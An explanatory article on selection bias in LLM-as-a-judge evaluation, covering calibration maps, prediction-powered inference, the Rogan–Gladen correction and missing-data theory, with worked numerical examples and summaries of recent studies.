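# Selection bias in evaluation data and when to recalibrate a judge on oracle labels

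## What are a proxy, an oracle label and a selected sample?

Selection bias in evaluation data is the error that arises when evaluators check a measuring instrument on examples that differ systematically from those they later use it to measure. In AI evaluation, the instrument is usually a language model that grades another language model's output, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Such a judge is inexpensive but makes systematic mistakes, so evaluators also collect a small number of expensive, trusted verdicts and use them to correct it. If those verdicts cover a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, evaluators can use standard statistics to make the correction. But people often review the outputs that looked odd or drew a complaint, or reuse verdicts on last quarter's system, and then the correction itself may be wrong.

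### Why evaluators score everything and label little

Cost is the reason to collect oracle labels for only a sample of answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model systems on about 5,000 prompts, which produced about 25,000 answers. Grading them all cost $55 with the trusted grader and $3.50 with a small judge model. The cheaper design used the judge on every answer and the trusted grader on a sample, which added $0.55 for a total of $4.05. These sums are small because the trusted grader was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Landesberg and Narayan expect human raters or business outcomes to fill that role in production, where the price gap is presumably much wider.

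At $55 for 25,000 grades, $0.55 pays for 250, or 5% of one system's answers. Landesberg and Narayan learned their correction on that system and reused it for the other four, which brought the total to $4.05. Labelling 5% of every system's answers would have brought it to $6.25, still about nine times cheaper than grading everything. The $4.05 leaves out the extra labels needed to check that the reuse is sound, which they estimate would add 10–20% at the start.

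Many evaluators skip the trusted grades altogether. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as polling the judge with several prompts. On Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, raw judge scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, but the 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. So a *ranking claim* (this system is better than that one) may hold with an uncorrected judge even when a *level claim* (this system gives a good answer 56% of the time) does not.

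The opposite course is to discard the judge and analyse only the trusted grades. This is valid if the grades come from a random sample, but it wastes information, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, a review of methods that combine many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. They list language model evaluation among the natural uses of these methods, alongside disease surveys and satellite monitoring.

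### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the model being evaluated, together with its prompt and settings. Changing the system prompt makes a new policy even if the model stays the same, and two of Landesberg and Narayan's five policies used the same model with different system prompts. The *target population* is everything the claim covers, specified by the kinds of item, the policy answering them and the period.

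The judge gives every item a *judge score*, S, which may be a number from 0 to 100 or just a pass or fail. This score is a *proxy*, a measurement used in place of another that is harder to obtain. Here, the harder one to obtain is the *oracle label*, Y, such as an expert's verdict or the result of running a program against its tests.

An oracle label is one that evaluators have decided to treat as the truth for a given purpose, though it may be inaccurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns against treating human judgment as a gold standard because annotators defer to authority, overlook misinformation and struggle with long or complex outputs.

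The items that have both S and Y form the *labelled slice*. From it evaluators learn a *calibration map*, a function f that turns a judge score, and perhaps other recorded features X, into an expected oracle label:

f(S, X) ≈ E[Y | S, X]

The function f gives the average oracle label among items with a given score and given features. Evaluators then apply f to all items that have only a score. *Recalibration* means learning f again, or correcting its output, with new oracle labels.

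### A running example

Suppose a policy has produced 10,000 answers, half of them short and half long, and the judge has marked each one pass or fail. Suppose also that every answer has an oracle label, though in practice nobody could get them all.

| Length | Judge score | Answers | Share truly good | Number truly good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Pass | 2,500 | 90% | 2,250 |
| Short | Fail | 2,500 | 30% | 750 |
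| Long | Pass | 4,000 | 60% | 2,400 |
| Long | Fail | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 6,500 passes (65%) | 10,000 | 56% | 5,600 |

The judge passes 65% of the answers, but only 56% are good. It passes 1,850 bad answers and fails 950 good ones, so it overcounts good answers by 900, which is the nine-point error.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this kind of error to two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it passes, here 4,650 of 5,600, or 83%. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 2,550 of 4,400, or 58%. The raw pass rate mixes the good answers that pass with the bad ones that slip through:

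0.83 × 0.56 + 0.42 × 0.44 ≈ 0.65

The two kinds of mistake would cancel only by luck.

The judge's errors also depend on the length of the answer. It passes one in eight of the bad short answers (250 of 2,000) but two in three of the bad long ones (1,600 of 2,400). It also passes 92% of the good long answers, compared with 75% of the good short ones. Researchers call this preference for longer answers, whatever their quality, *verbosity bias*, and it is strong in this example. If one policy had written the short answers and another the long ones, the judge would rank the long-answer policy higher, passing 80% of its answers against 50% for the other. In fact only 52% of the long answers are good, compared with 60% of the short ones, so here even the ranking claim fails.

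A calibration map for this policy that uses only the score assigns 71.5% (4,650 of 6,500) to a pass and 27.1% (950 of 3,500) to a fail. A map that also uses length assigns the four percentages in the table. Both maps average 56% over all 10,000 answers.

### Three choices that can each be selective

An evaluation involves at least three separate sampling choices, although people speak of "the sample" as if it were drawn once. Making one of these choices carefully does not improve the others.

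One source of selection is the choice of items. Landesberg and Narayan drew their prompts at random from English opening turns on Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with anonymous models. They report dropping 39 of 5,000 prompts for technical reasons. Their averages therefore describe the kind of English opening turns that visitors to that site type. More oracle labels on the same prompts would make those averages more precise but would not extend them to long conversations or other languages.

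*Label selection* occurs when a rule, intended or not, gives items unequal chances of getting an oracle label. Such rules are common. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three language models relabelled a dataset by majority vote, and humans then reviewed the "inconsistent samples". This is a sensible way to clean data, but a labelled sample chosen this way would overrepresent contested items. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) deals with a more extreme case, in which selective human review yields confirmed good outputs but no confirmed bad ones, so an unlabelled output could be good or bad.

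The remaining choice is which policy and period the labels come from. It is easy to miss because the labelled slice may be a random sample of the wrong population. Landesberg and Narayan stress that the relation between score and outcome can change while the prompts stay identical, as when a new policy writes in a different style and the judge has a bias about style. Suppose a team had labelled a random slice of answers in March, when its policy wrote mostly short ones, and in June used the resulting map on the mixture in the table. The March labels would describe a different population from the June answers, even though the slice was drawn at random.

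The judge can change as well. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) examined judges whose prompts contain a few worked examples of grading, and found that the balance of verdicts in those examples could inflate the judge's scores. The effect ran in only one direction, but this pattern rests on a single rejection-heavy set of examples per dataset. The paper recommends validating a judge against humans on each target distribution. When the judge changes, evaluators can keep the old oracle labels but need to pair them with new scores, which they can get cheaply by running the new judge on the same answers.

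### Three ways for a label to be missing

An item without an oracle label is a record with a missing value. Statisticians have had a theory of missing values since Rubin (1976) asked, in *Inference and Missing Data*, when an analyst may ignore the process that made them missing. L is 1 if an item receives an oracle label and 0 if it does not, and Z is everything recorded about the item, including its judge score. The *labelling probability* is the probability that L = 1.

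- *Missing completely at random*: the labelling probability is the same for every item. A script picks 500 of the 10,000 answers by lottery.
- *Missing at random*: the labelling probability may vary with Z, but among items alike in Z it does not vary with Y. In symbols, Pr(L = 1 | Z, Y) = e(Z). The team labels 8% of the long answers and 2% of the short ones, and keeps the lengths on file.
- *Missing not at random*: even among items alike in Z, the labelling probability depends on Y. Experts label the answers that users complain about, and users complain about bad answers.

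"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because it covers deliberate rules such as labelling long answers at four times the rate of short ones. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* fairly credits Rubin with the idea behind the whole classification, but not all the names are his. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin never used the term "missing completely at random" in his 1976 paper. He paired "missing at random" with a separate condition, "observed at random", and the two together amount to the lottery case.

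Seaman and colleagues also found a deeper ambiguity. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of missing data that occurred, while most later authors' definitions cover every pattern the process could have produced. If experts happen to label every answer in one small batch, nothing is missing, so the batch meets Rubin's definition even if the labelling rule favours bad answers. Evaluators who plan to keep using a labelling rule need the later, stricter definition because it applies to the rule itself.

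The formula in the list treats each item separately, but some labelling rules link items together. If a reviewer reads answers in order and stops at the tenth bad one, whether item 300 gets a label depends on the outcomes of the items before it. Under the general definition that Seaman and colleagues give, which covers the whole pattern of missing labels at once, these labels can still be missing at random, because the decision to stop depends only on outcomes the reviewer has already recorded.

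The class also depends on what the team records, which matters more in practice. If the team uses the rule that labels 8% of long answers and 2% of short ones, but deletes the column with the lengths, the labels become missing not at random. Among passed answers, 60% of the long ones are good, against 90% of the short ones, so a passed answer that receives a label is more likely to be bad than one that does not, and the remaining records don't explain the difference. Coarse records can cause a similar problem. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024) note in *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization* that labels that are missing at random given exact features may no longer be so once an analyst sorts the features into bins.

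An unrecorded cause can make selection depend on quality even if nobody looks at quality when choosing what to label. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that wears out and skips more readings over time, while the heavier objects happen to come later. An evaluation team has the same problem if its reviewers tire and skip more items towards the end of a quarter, just as a new version of the policy goes live, and it keeps no dates. Song and colleagues made labelling depend directly on the outcome in simulations with housing prices, and every method they tried gave biased estimates.

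### Positivity

*Positivity* is the condition that every kind of item in the target population has some chance of receiving an oracle label. Without it, knowing the labelling rule is of little help, because some kinds of item are never labelled. Lee and colleagues assume a labelling probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every value of the features. Estimating a policy's average quality requires only that the probability be above 0, because the quality of items that are always labelled doesn't have to be inferred.

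Positivity and missingness at random are separate conditions. Suppose the team sends a random tenth of the failed answers to experts and none of the passed ones. Labelling then depends only on the judge score, which the team has for every item, so the labels are missing at random. But the 6,500 passed answers have no chance of being labelled, so positivity fails. The experts' 350 verdicts would show that about 27% of the failed answers are good, but the passed answers could still be anywhere from all bad to all good.

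A chance barely above zero does not help much either, which is why Song and colleagues describe the condition as a probability "bounded away from zero". If each of the 2,500 short passed answers has a one in a thousand chance of being labeled, the team can expect two or three labels from a quarter of its data. The condition refers to the target population, so labels from a different population can violate it even if every item there was labeled. If the March policy never wrote a long answer, a slice that covers every March answer contains no evidence about the long answers, which are half of the answers in the table.

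## How does recalibration correct a judge when labels are a random sample?

When answers are selected at random for oracle labelling, the labelled answers, and the judge's mistakes on them, are representative of the full set apart from chance differences. Evaluators can therefore measure those mistakes and correct for them in the judge's average over the full set. Several methods do this, and all of them converge to the true value given enough random labels, so the choice between them depends on precision. Some are less precise than using the oracle labels alone.

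Suppose the team in the running example labels 200 of its 10,000 answers by lottery, and the sample happens to mirror the full set exactly:

| Judge score | Labelled | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 130 | 93 | 37 |
| Fail | 70 | 19 | 51 |
| All | 200 | 112 | 88 |

A real sample would miss these proportions by a little. How far such misses throw off the final estimate depends on the method.

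### Adding the average residual

The simplest correction treats the judge's score as a prediction of the label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The residual (label minus prediction) is +1 for the 19 good answers that the judge failed, −1 for the 37 bad answers that it passed, and 0 for the other 144. The average residual is (19 − 37)/200 = −0.09. Adding this to the judge's pass rate of 0.65 over all 10,000 answers gives 0.56, the true share of good answers.

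Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general framework on this idea. With n scored items, and m labelled ones drawn at random, their estimate of an average is:

estimate = average of S over the n scored items + average of (Y − S) over the m labelled items

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y − S)/m + Var(S)/n)

The method requires no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. The interval remains valid even if the judge is poor, though it will be wider. For a simple average, the method is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. They extended it to other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients.

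The predictions must be independent of the labels used to correct them. Song and colleagues call breaking this rule "double-dipping", and in their housing-price data it produced intervals that were too narrow. An off-the-shelf judge normally satisfies the rule. A team would break it by rewriting the judge's prompt until the scores matched these 200 labels and then using the same labels to estimate the remaining error.

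### Learning the calibration map

Using the raw score as the prediction means treating every passed answer as good and every failed one as bad. The calibration map instead predicts the share of good answers in the labelled slice, which is 71.5% for a pass and 27.1% for a fail. Averaged over all the answers, these predictions again give 56%.

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 has too many possible scores to estimate a separate rate for each. Landesberg and Narayan use *isotonic regression*, which finds the function with the smallest sum of squared residuals among those that never fall as the score rises. The result is a step function. Suppose there are ten labelled answers at each of the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the shares that are good are 30%, 50%, 40% and 80%. Because the share falls between 70 and 80, the procedure merges those two groups and assigns both their joint rate, 45%, which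 leaves steps at 30%, 45% and 80%.

Merging groups leaves the overall average unchanged, here at 50%. Isotonic regression is therefore *mean-preserving*, which means that the average prediction over the labelled items always equals the average label. If a judge scores everything ten points too high, the map removes the whole offset.

A map that uses only the score cannot account for a judge's preference for long answers. Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage version first fits a smooth curve that predicts the label from both score and length. It then ranks the items by that prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks. Isotonic regression preserves the mean whatever model produced the ranking, so evaluators can use almost any model for the first stage. In the running example, the ranking from lowest to highest would be long fails (20% good), short fails (30%), long passes (60%) and short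 passes (90%).

### The augmented estimator

Averaging the map's output over all scored items gives an estimate, but the estimate keeps any error the map picked up from its small training sample. Adding the average residual from the items used to fit the map doesn't change the estimate, because isotonic regression makes those residuals average to zero.

Evaluators get informative residuals by *cross-fitting*. They split the labelled items into, say, five groups, or folds. For each fold they fit the map on the other four and compute residuals on the one left out. The *augmented estimator* uses these out-of-fold residuals:

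estimate = average of f(S, X) over the n scored items + average of (Y − f₋(S, X)) over the m labelled items

Here f is the map fitted on all the labels, and f₋ is the map fitted without the item's fold.

Landesberg and Narayan derive this estimator from the theory of missing data, as do Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) separately in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Without further assumptions, that theory gives a lower limit on the large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator. Under random labelling, the augmented estimator reaches this limit if the fitted map converges to the true relation between score and label.

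### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A calibration map records how often a passed answer is good. One can also start from how often a good answer passes, which is the judge's sensitivity. Rogan and Gladen took this route in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts their formula to language-model judges. If p is the judge's pass rate, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, then

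p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true share of good answers. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the example's sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.58, the corrected share is (0.65 + 0.58 − 1)/(0.83 + 0.58 − 1) = 0.23/0.41, or about 0.56.

The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by 0.41 multiplies any chance error in the numerator by about 2.4, and the formula becomes useless when J is near 0.

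### How much each label is worth

All these methods give 56% in the example because the sample has exactly the same proportions as the population. Across many real samples, their estimates would vary around 56% by different amounts. The squared standard error of each estimate is roughly a constant, the variance per label, divided by the number of labels, so we can compare the methods by their variance per label.

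With oracle labels alone, the variance is that of a yes-or-no outcome, 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246. With the calibration map, only the variation in labels within the judge's passes and within its fails remains, which is 0.65 × 0.715 × 0.285 + 0.35 × 0.271 × 0.729 = 0.202. The raw differences between label and score have a variance of 56/200 − 0.09² = 0.272.

| Method | Variance per label | Labels needed to match 200 used alone |
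|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels alone | 0.246 | 200 |
| Raw score plus average residual | 0.272 | 221 |
| Map using the score | 0.202 | 164 |
| Map using score and length | 0.187 | 152 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.108 | 899 |

(The last column ignores the small extra error from having only 10,000 scores.)

Calibration with the score alone saves only about 18% of the labels, even with 10,000 judge scores, because the correlation between score and label is weak, about 0.43. For a pass/fail judge, the fraction of labels saved equals the square of that correlation. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels, and one with 0.9 would save about four fifths.

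The raw-score correction is worse than having no judge. Song and colleagues' variance formula implies that, when labels are scarce, this correction helps only if the covariance of label and score exceeds half the variance of the score. For a pass/fail judge, the share of good answers must be more than 50 percentage points higher among passes than among fails. Here the gap is 71.5 − 27.1 = 44.4 points.

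A later version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, repairs this by multiplying the score by a tuning constant λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average score of the unlabelled items − average score of the labelled items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value in the example is about 0.44, close to the difference between the two good rates. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass/fail scores, the optimally tuned version is equivalent in large samples to the augmented estimator. The two can differ when scores have more than two levels, because λ only rescales the scores, while a map from scores to outcomes can be nonlinear. In their simulations with a three-level rating, every corrected method produced valid confidence intervals, but flexible maps gave narrower ones when the relation between rating and outcome was nonlinear.

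*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also proves that, under random labelling, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger variance than the original prediction-powered method unless the judge is perfect. The plain-language summary on the paper's conference page makes a more cautious claim, that calibration is more reliable "often, though not always".

### Tests against human votes

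Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using 414 to 494 votes per pairing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The researchers used a random tenth of the votes as oracle labels and repeated the random split 1,000 times.

The 90% intervals from the augmented estimator and tuned PPI++ contained the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The untuned method's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. In several pairings, intervals around the raw judge average never contained the true win rate. In one pairing they almost always did, because GPT-5.2's errors happened to cancel.

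Chen and colleagues did not include oracle labels alone in this comparison. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and the textbook formula for that many labels gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide without a judge. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision on this data, which is unsurprising given their J values of 0.14 to 0.46. The augmented estimator is guaranteed to be no worse than labels alone, but only in large samples.

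*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares its own Rogan–Gladen method with human labels alone and reaches a similar result. On Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than the estimate from human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. According to the paper's formula, if a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and is right less than 85% of the time, the correction cannot beat human labels alone at any true success rate. At 90% accuracy, the correction has the lower variance when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

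The paper mainly recommends replacing raw pass rates with a corrected rate and an interval that accounts for chance variation in both the scored and the labelled items. In its simulations with 1,000 scored and 200 labelled items, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except when the true rate had one of a few values.

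It also recommends choosing how many good and bad answers to label, after a small pilot of perhaps ten of each. Evaluators cannot know which answers are good before labelling them, so this is practical mainly for those who already have answers known to be good or bad. In the running example, even the best split would lower the variance per label only from 1.11 to 1.09.

Landesberg and Narayan ran their own comparison on 9,999 preference pairs from Arena, where the judge's average J was 0.41, the same as in the running example. Both methods had near-nominal coverage, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nine times wider. They attribute the extra width to dividing by J and to reducing a continuous score to pass or fail, which discards information. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it tolerates a change in the share of good answers between the labelled set and the target, which doesn't help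 when the labels are a random sample of the target.

### Why the interval must include the map's uncertainty

A calibration map is estimated from labels, so the confidence interval must allow for error in the map. In the running example, the map's two rates come from only 200 labels, and a different 200 would have given different rates. Allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 56% ± 6.2 points. Treating the map as fixed and its 10,000 outputs as 10,000 measurements gives ± 0.4 points, an interval about one-fifteenth as wide that would contain the truth about one time in ten. The 200 labels with no judge give ± 6.9 points.

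Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect for three ways of building a 95% interval. When they treated the map as fixed, 15% to 52% of intervals contained the true value, depending on the number of prompts and labels. They then tried a *jackknife*, which refits the map several times, leaving out one fold of labels each time, and adds the variation between the resulting estimates to the variance. Coverage rose to between 70% and 89%.

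A *bootstrap* with the augmented estimator did best, at 93% to 99%. It resamples the prompts with replacement, refits the map on the labelled items in the sample, and recomputes the estimate. This is repeated 2,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the estimates. Drawing whole prompts keeps together the answers that different policies gave to the same prompt. The jackknife fell short because it widens the interval without correcting the bias that comes from fitting the map on a few labels and applying it to everything. Refitting an isotonic map is fast, so the bootstrap takes very little time compared with collecting the answers.

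*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which of these sources of error an evaluation's interval covers. It also recommends reporting the name of the correction, the number of labels, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval. When J is low, the corrected estimate may be unstable.

### The Arena experiment

The largest test of the calibration approach in this literature is the Arena experiment in Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation*. It used 4,961 prompts and five policies:

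- *Base* was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a standard system prompt.
- *Clone* was the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- *Premium* was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- *Parallel universe* was the base model with an unusual system prompt, which told it to imagine several possible responses and give the one that most improved the user's life.
- *Unhelpful* had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

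GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the experimenters rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They also collected oracle scores for every answer, so they could hide most of those scores, estimate each policy's average from the rest, and check the result. They tried 13 estimators with five sample sizes and five label shares from 5% to 100%, repeating each combination 50 times.

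Calibration cut the typical error in a policy's average from 0.083 to 0.023. About 95% of the 95% intervals computed with calibration and the bootstrap contained the true value, while none of the intervals around the raw averages did. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the map learned on the base policy was badly wrong.

Calibration changed the ranking of policies less than their levels. A map of the score alone raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 90.9% to 91.8%. Adding answer length raised it to 94.4%, averaged over all sample sizes and label shares, but also raised the typical error from 0.022 to 0.026. Landesberg and Narayan recommend including length by default. A team that has few labels and wants only the level of one policy could reasonably prefer the score-only map.

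The oracle was GPT-5, not a human grader, and it received the same grading instructions as the judge. The two graders differed only in the underlying model and in a setting that made GPT-5's scores vary somewhat from run to run. The experiment therefore shows that a small OpenAI model can be calibrated to a large one applying the same rubric. Human experts may well disagree with the judge in less regular ways, and a map would then leave more error. A smaller test on programming problems provides some evidence with a different kind of oracle, since its labels came from running the code against unit tests. Once at least 10% of the items had labels, calibration reduced error by 32% to 84% for the policies on which the map held.

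The judge and the oracle agreed only moderately, even with a shared rubric. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample from the experiment with 480 labelled answers from the base policy, and found a correlation of 0.39 between judge and oracle. The judge gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0.85, and its average was 0.84, against the oracle's 0.75. That gap is about the size of the raw error in the full experiment, which suggests that calibration helped mainly by removing a fairly constant overestimate. With a correlation of 0.39, a straight-line correction would reduce the labels needed for a single policy by only about 15%, close to the 18% in the running example.

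Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring them, and proposes calibrating comparisons instead. Evaluators would use labelled pairs of answers to the same prompt to learn how often the oracle prefers the higher-scoring answer for a given difference in the judge's scores. Averaging these probabilities over all prompts estimates how often one policy beats another. The judge gave different scores in 26 of the public sample's 49 pairs, and picked the oracle's preferred answer in 22 of them. It gave equal scores in the other 23, mostly where the policies were similar. A win rate can support claims about how policies rank, but not about whether a policy meets an absolute standard.

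### Dividing a budget between scores and labels

A team with a fixed budget has to choose how many items to score and how many to label. Landesberg and Narayan approximate the variance of the final estimate as

variance ≈ a/n + b/m

where n is the number of scored items and m the number of labels. In the running example, a is the variance of the map's predictions (0.045) and b is the variance of the residuals (0.202). If a score costs c and a label costs C, the total cost is cn + Cm. Minimising the variance for a given total gives a square-root rule:

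m/n = √(b/a) × √(c/C)

If labels become four times as expensive, a team should halve the number of labels per score. After a pilot, the team can easily check whether its allocation follows this rule. At the best allocation, the ratio of label-related variance to score-related variance equals the ratio of spending on labels to spending on scores. If labels account for a larger share of the variance than of the spending, the team should buy more labels.

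In the running example, √(b/a) is about 2.1. If a label costs 16 times as much as a score, as in the Arena experiment, the optimal share of items to label is about 53%. If a label costs 1,000 times as much, as an expert's verdict might, the share falls to about 7%. Labelling 200 of 10,000 answers would be optimal only if a label cost 11,000 times as much as a score.

Landesberg and Narayan's cheapest design looks short of labels by the same test. With 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, uncertainty in the map made up about 90% of the variance, nine times the rest, yet the design spent only 80 cents on labels for every dollar on scores. On those figures, the best share of prompts to label is nearer 17%. They also advise spreading a given number of labels over more prompts. This is compatible with the square-root rule, because extra scores always help when the number of labels is fixed.

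The rule assumes that the judge is worth paying for. In the running example, the judge's scores are worth buying only if a label costs more than about 20 times as much as a score. At 16 to one, a team evaluating a single policy would do slightly better to spend its whole budget on labels. The calculation changes when one set of labels serves several policies, which is how the Arena experiment achieved much of its saving, but the map must then hold for policies that contributed no labels.

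## How does choosing which items get labels break the link between score and outcome?

The usual corrections for a judge rely on choosing the labelled answers at random. The average outcome is then the same among labelled answers, unlabelled answers and all answers together, as Yu, Qi and Zhang point out in *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics*.

When people or software choose the items for some other reason, the labelled items may differ from the rest, and a calibration map learned from them may be wrong. How unbalanced the labelled items look is a poor guide to how wrong the map is. For example, the map can stay accurate when failed answers are labelled at five times the rate of passed ones. It can also be badly wrong when the rule for choosing items uses neither the score nor the outcome.

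### The bias at a single score

A map that uses only the judge score estimates one number for each score s, the average oracle label among items with that score. Let e be an item's labelling probability, which may depend on anything, including the outcome. An item with e = 10% turns up in the labelled slice five times as often as an item with e = 2%. The labelled items therefore give a weighted average of the outcomes, with e as the weight:

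labelled average at s = E[eY | S = s] / E[e | S = s]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

E[eY | S = s] = E[e | S = s] × E[Y | S = s] + Cov(e, Y | S = s)

Dividing by E[e | S = s] leaves the true average, E[Y | S = s], plus an error:

bias at s = Cov(e, Y | S = s) / E[e | S = s]

This error remains in a large sample, and chance error adds to it. The error in the final estimate is the average of these biases over all scored items. If the map also uses features such as length, the same formula applies within each combination of score and features.

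The bias is zero if labelling probability and outcome are uncorrelated among items with the same score, even if labelling probability varies between scores. Multiplying every labelling probability by ten multiplies both its covariance with outcome and its average by ten, so the bias, which is the ratio of the two, doesn't change.

Often the items at one score fall into two groups with different labelling probabilities, e₁ and e₂, and different shares of good answers, y₁ and y₂. If labelling is random within each group, and w is the first group's share of the items, the covariance is

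Cov(e, Y | S = s) = w(1 − w) × (e₁ − e₂) × (y₁ − y₂)

The map from score to outcome goes wrong only if short and long answers differ both in how often they are labelled and in how good they are at a given score. Labelling short answers more often does no harm if short and long answers with the same score are equally good.

This kind of selection is easy to mistake for a change in the judge or the policy. Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that systematically hiding certain labels can make the relation between features and outcomes appear to shift.

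### Selection as a common effect

Epidemiologists explain selection bias with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a *collider*, and looking only at cases with a particular value of a collider can create an association between its causes. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population. A patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they came for some other reason. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the same effect among hospital patients, where it is called Berkson's bias.

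Membership of a sample can be a collider too. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that selection can distort associations as well as averages, although researchers often assume that associations are largely unaffected. A calibration map is an association between score and outcome, so their argument applies to it directly.

The diagram for the running example has an arrow from quality to the judge score, because the score partly reflects quality. A second arrow runs from length to the judge score, because the judge scores answers higher for being long. A third runs from length to quality, because the short answers are somewhat better. The last variable is whether an answer gets a label, and the labelling rule determines which arrows point into it.

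Suppose experts review every answer that the judge fails and every answer that draws a complaint, and that users complain about 10% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, whatever the judge's verdict. Whether an answer gets labelled now depends on both its score and its quality. Passed answers enter the labelled slice only through complaints, so the passed answers in it are mostly bad (185 bad and 93 good). In this slice, 33% of the passed answers are good, compared with 27% of the failed ones. That gap is 6 points, while the true gap is 44, so an evaluator relying on the slice would conclude that the judge is almost worthless.

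The judge's verdict is a common effect of quality and length, which makes selecting by length riskier than it looks. Among all answers, 60% of the short ones are good, compared with 52% of the long ones, a difference of 8 points. Among passed answers, the difference is 30 points, because a long answer may have passed on its length, while a short one usually passed because it was good. Even if short and long answers were equally good overall, the judge's preference for length would create a gap of about 25 points among the passed answers.

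### Three labelling rules

Three rules for labelling the 10,000 answers show that the link between score and outcome among labelled answers depends on which variables have arrows into labelling. The counts below are the averages expected under each rule.

Under rule A, labelling depends only on the judge score. The team sends 2% of the passed answers and 10% of the failed ones to experts, perhaps because it wants to understand the failures. The labelled slice has 130 passed answers, of which 93 are good, and 350 failed ones, of which 95 are good. In total, 188 of the 480 labelled answers are good, or 39%, which is 17 points below the rate among all answers.

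The map is still correct under this selection. Every passed answer had the same chance of a label, as did every failed answer, so the covariance is zero within each group. The map assigns 71.5% to a pass and 27.1% to a fail, as it would if the labeled answers were chosen at random, and averages 56% over all 10,000 answers.

Adding the average residual to the raw pass rate does not work under rule A. In the slice, the judge failed 95 good answers and passed 37 bad ones, so the average residual is (95 − 37)/480, or +0.12, when the true figure is −0.09. Adding it moves the estimate from 65% to 77%, which is 21 points too high. This happens because the average pools passes and fails, and fails are heavily overrepresented in the slice. The map keeps the two separate and gives the right estimate. With random labels, the two methods would differ only in precision.

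Under rule B, labelling depends on length. The team labels 9% of the short answers and 1% of the long ones, as might happen if experts could choose what to review and preferred a quick read. Short answers are 38.5% of the passes, so the covariance among the passes is

0.385 × 0.615 × (0.09 − 0.01) × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.0057

The average labelling probability of a passed answer is 4.1%, which gives a bias of 0.0057/0.041, or 13.9 points. The map therefore assigns 85.5% to a pass instead of 71.5%. The bias among fails is only 2.4 points, because short and long fails differ less in quality. Weighted by the shares of passes and fails, the total error is 0.65 × 13.9 + 0.35 × 2.4 = 9.9 points, and the estimate is 65.9%. The raw pass rate was 65%, so the 500 expert verdicts did not improve the estimate.

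Discarding the judge would have given a better estimate. Of the 500 labelled answers, 59.2% are good, which is only about three points too high. The map makes this error much larger because it applies a rate learned almost entirely from short passes to 6,500 passes, most of which are long.

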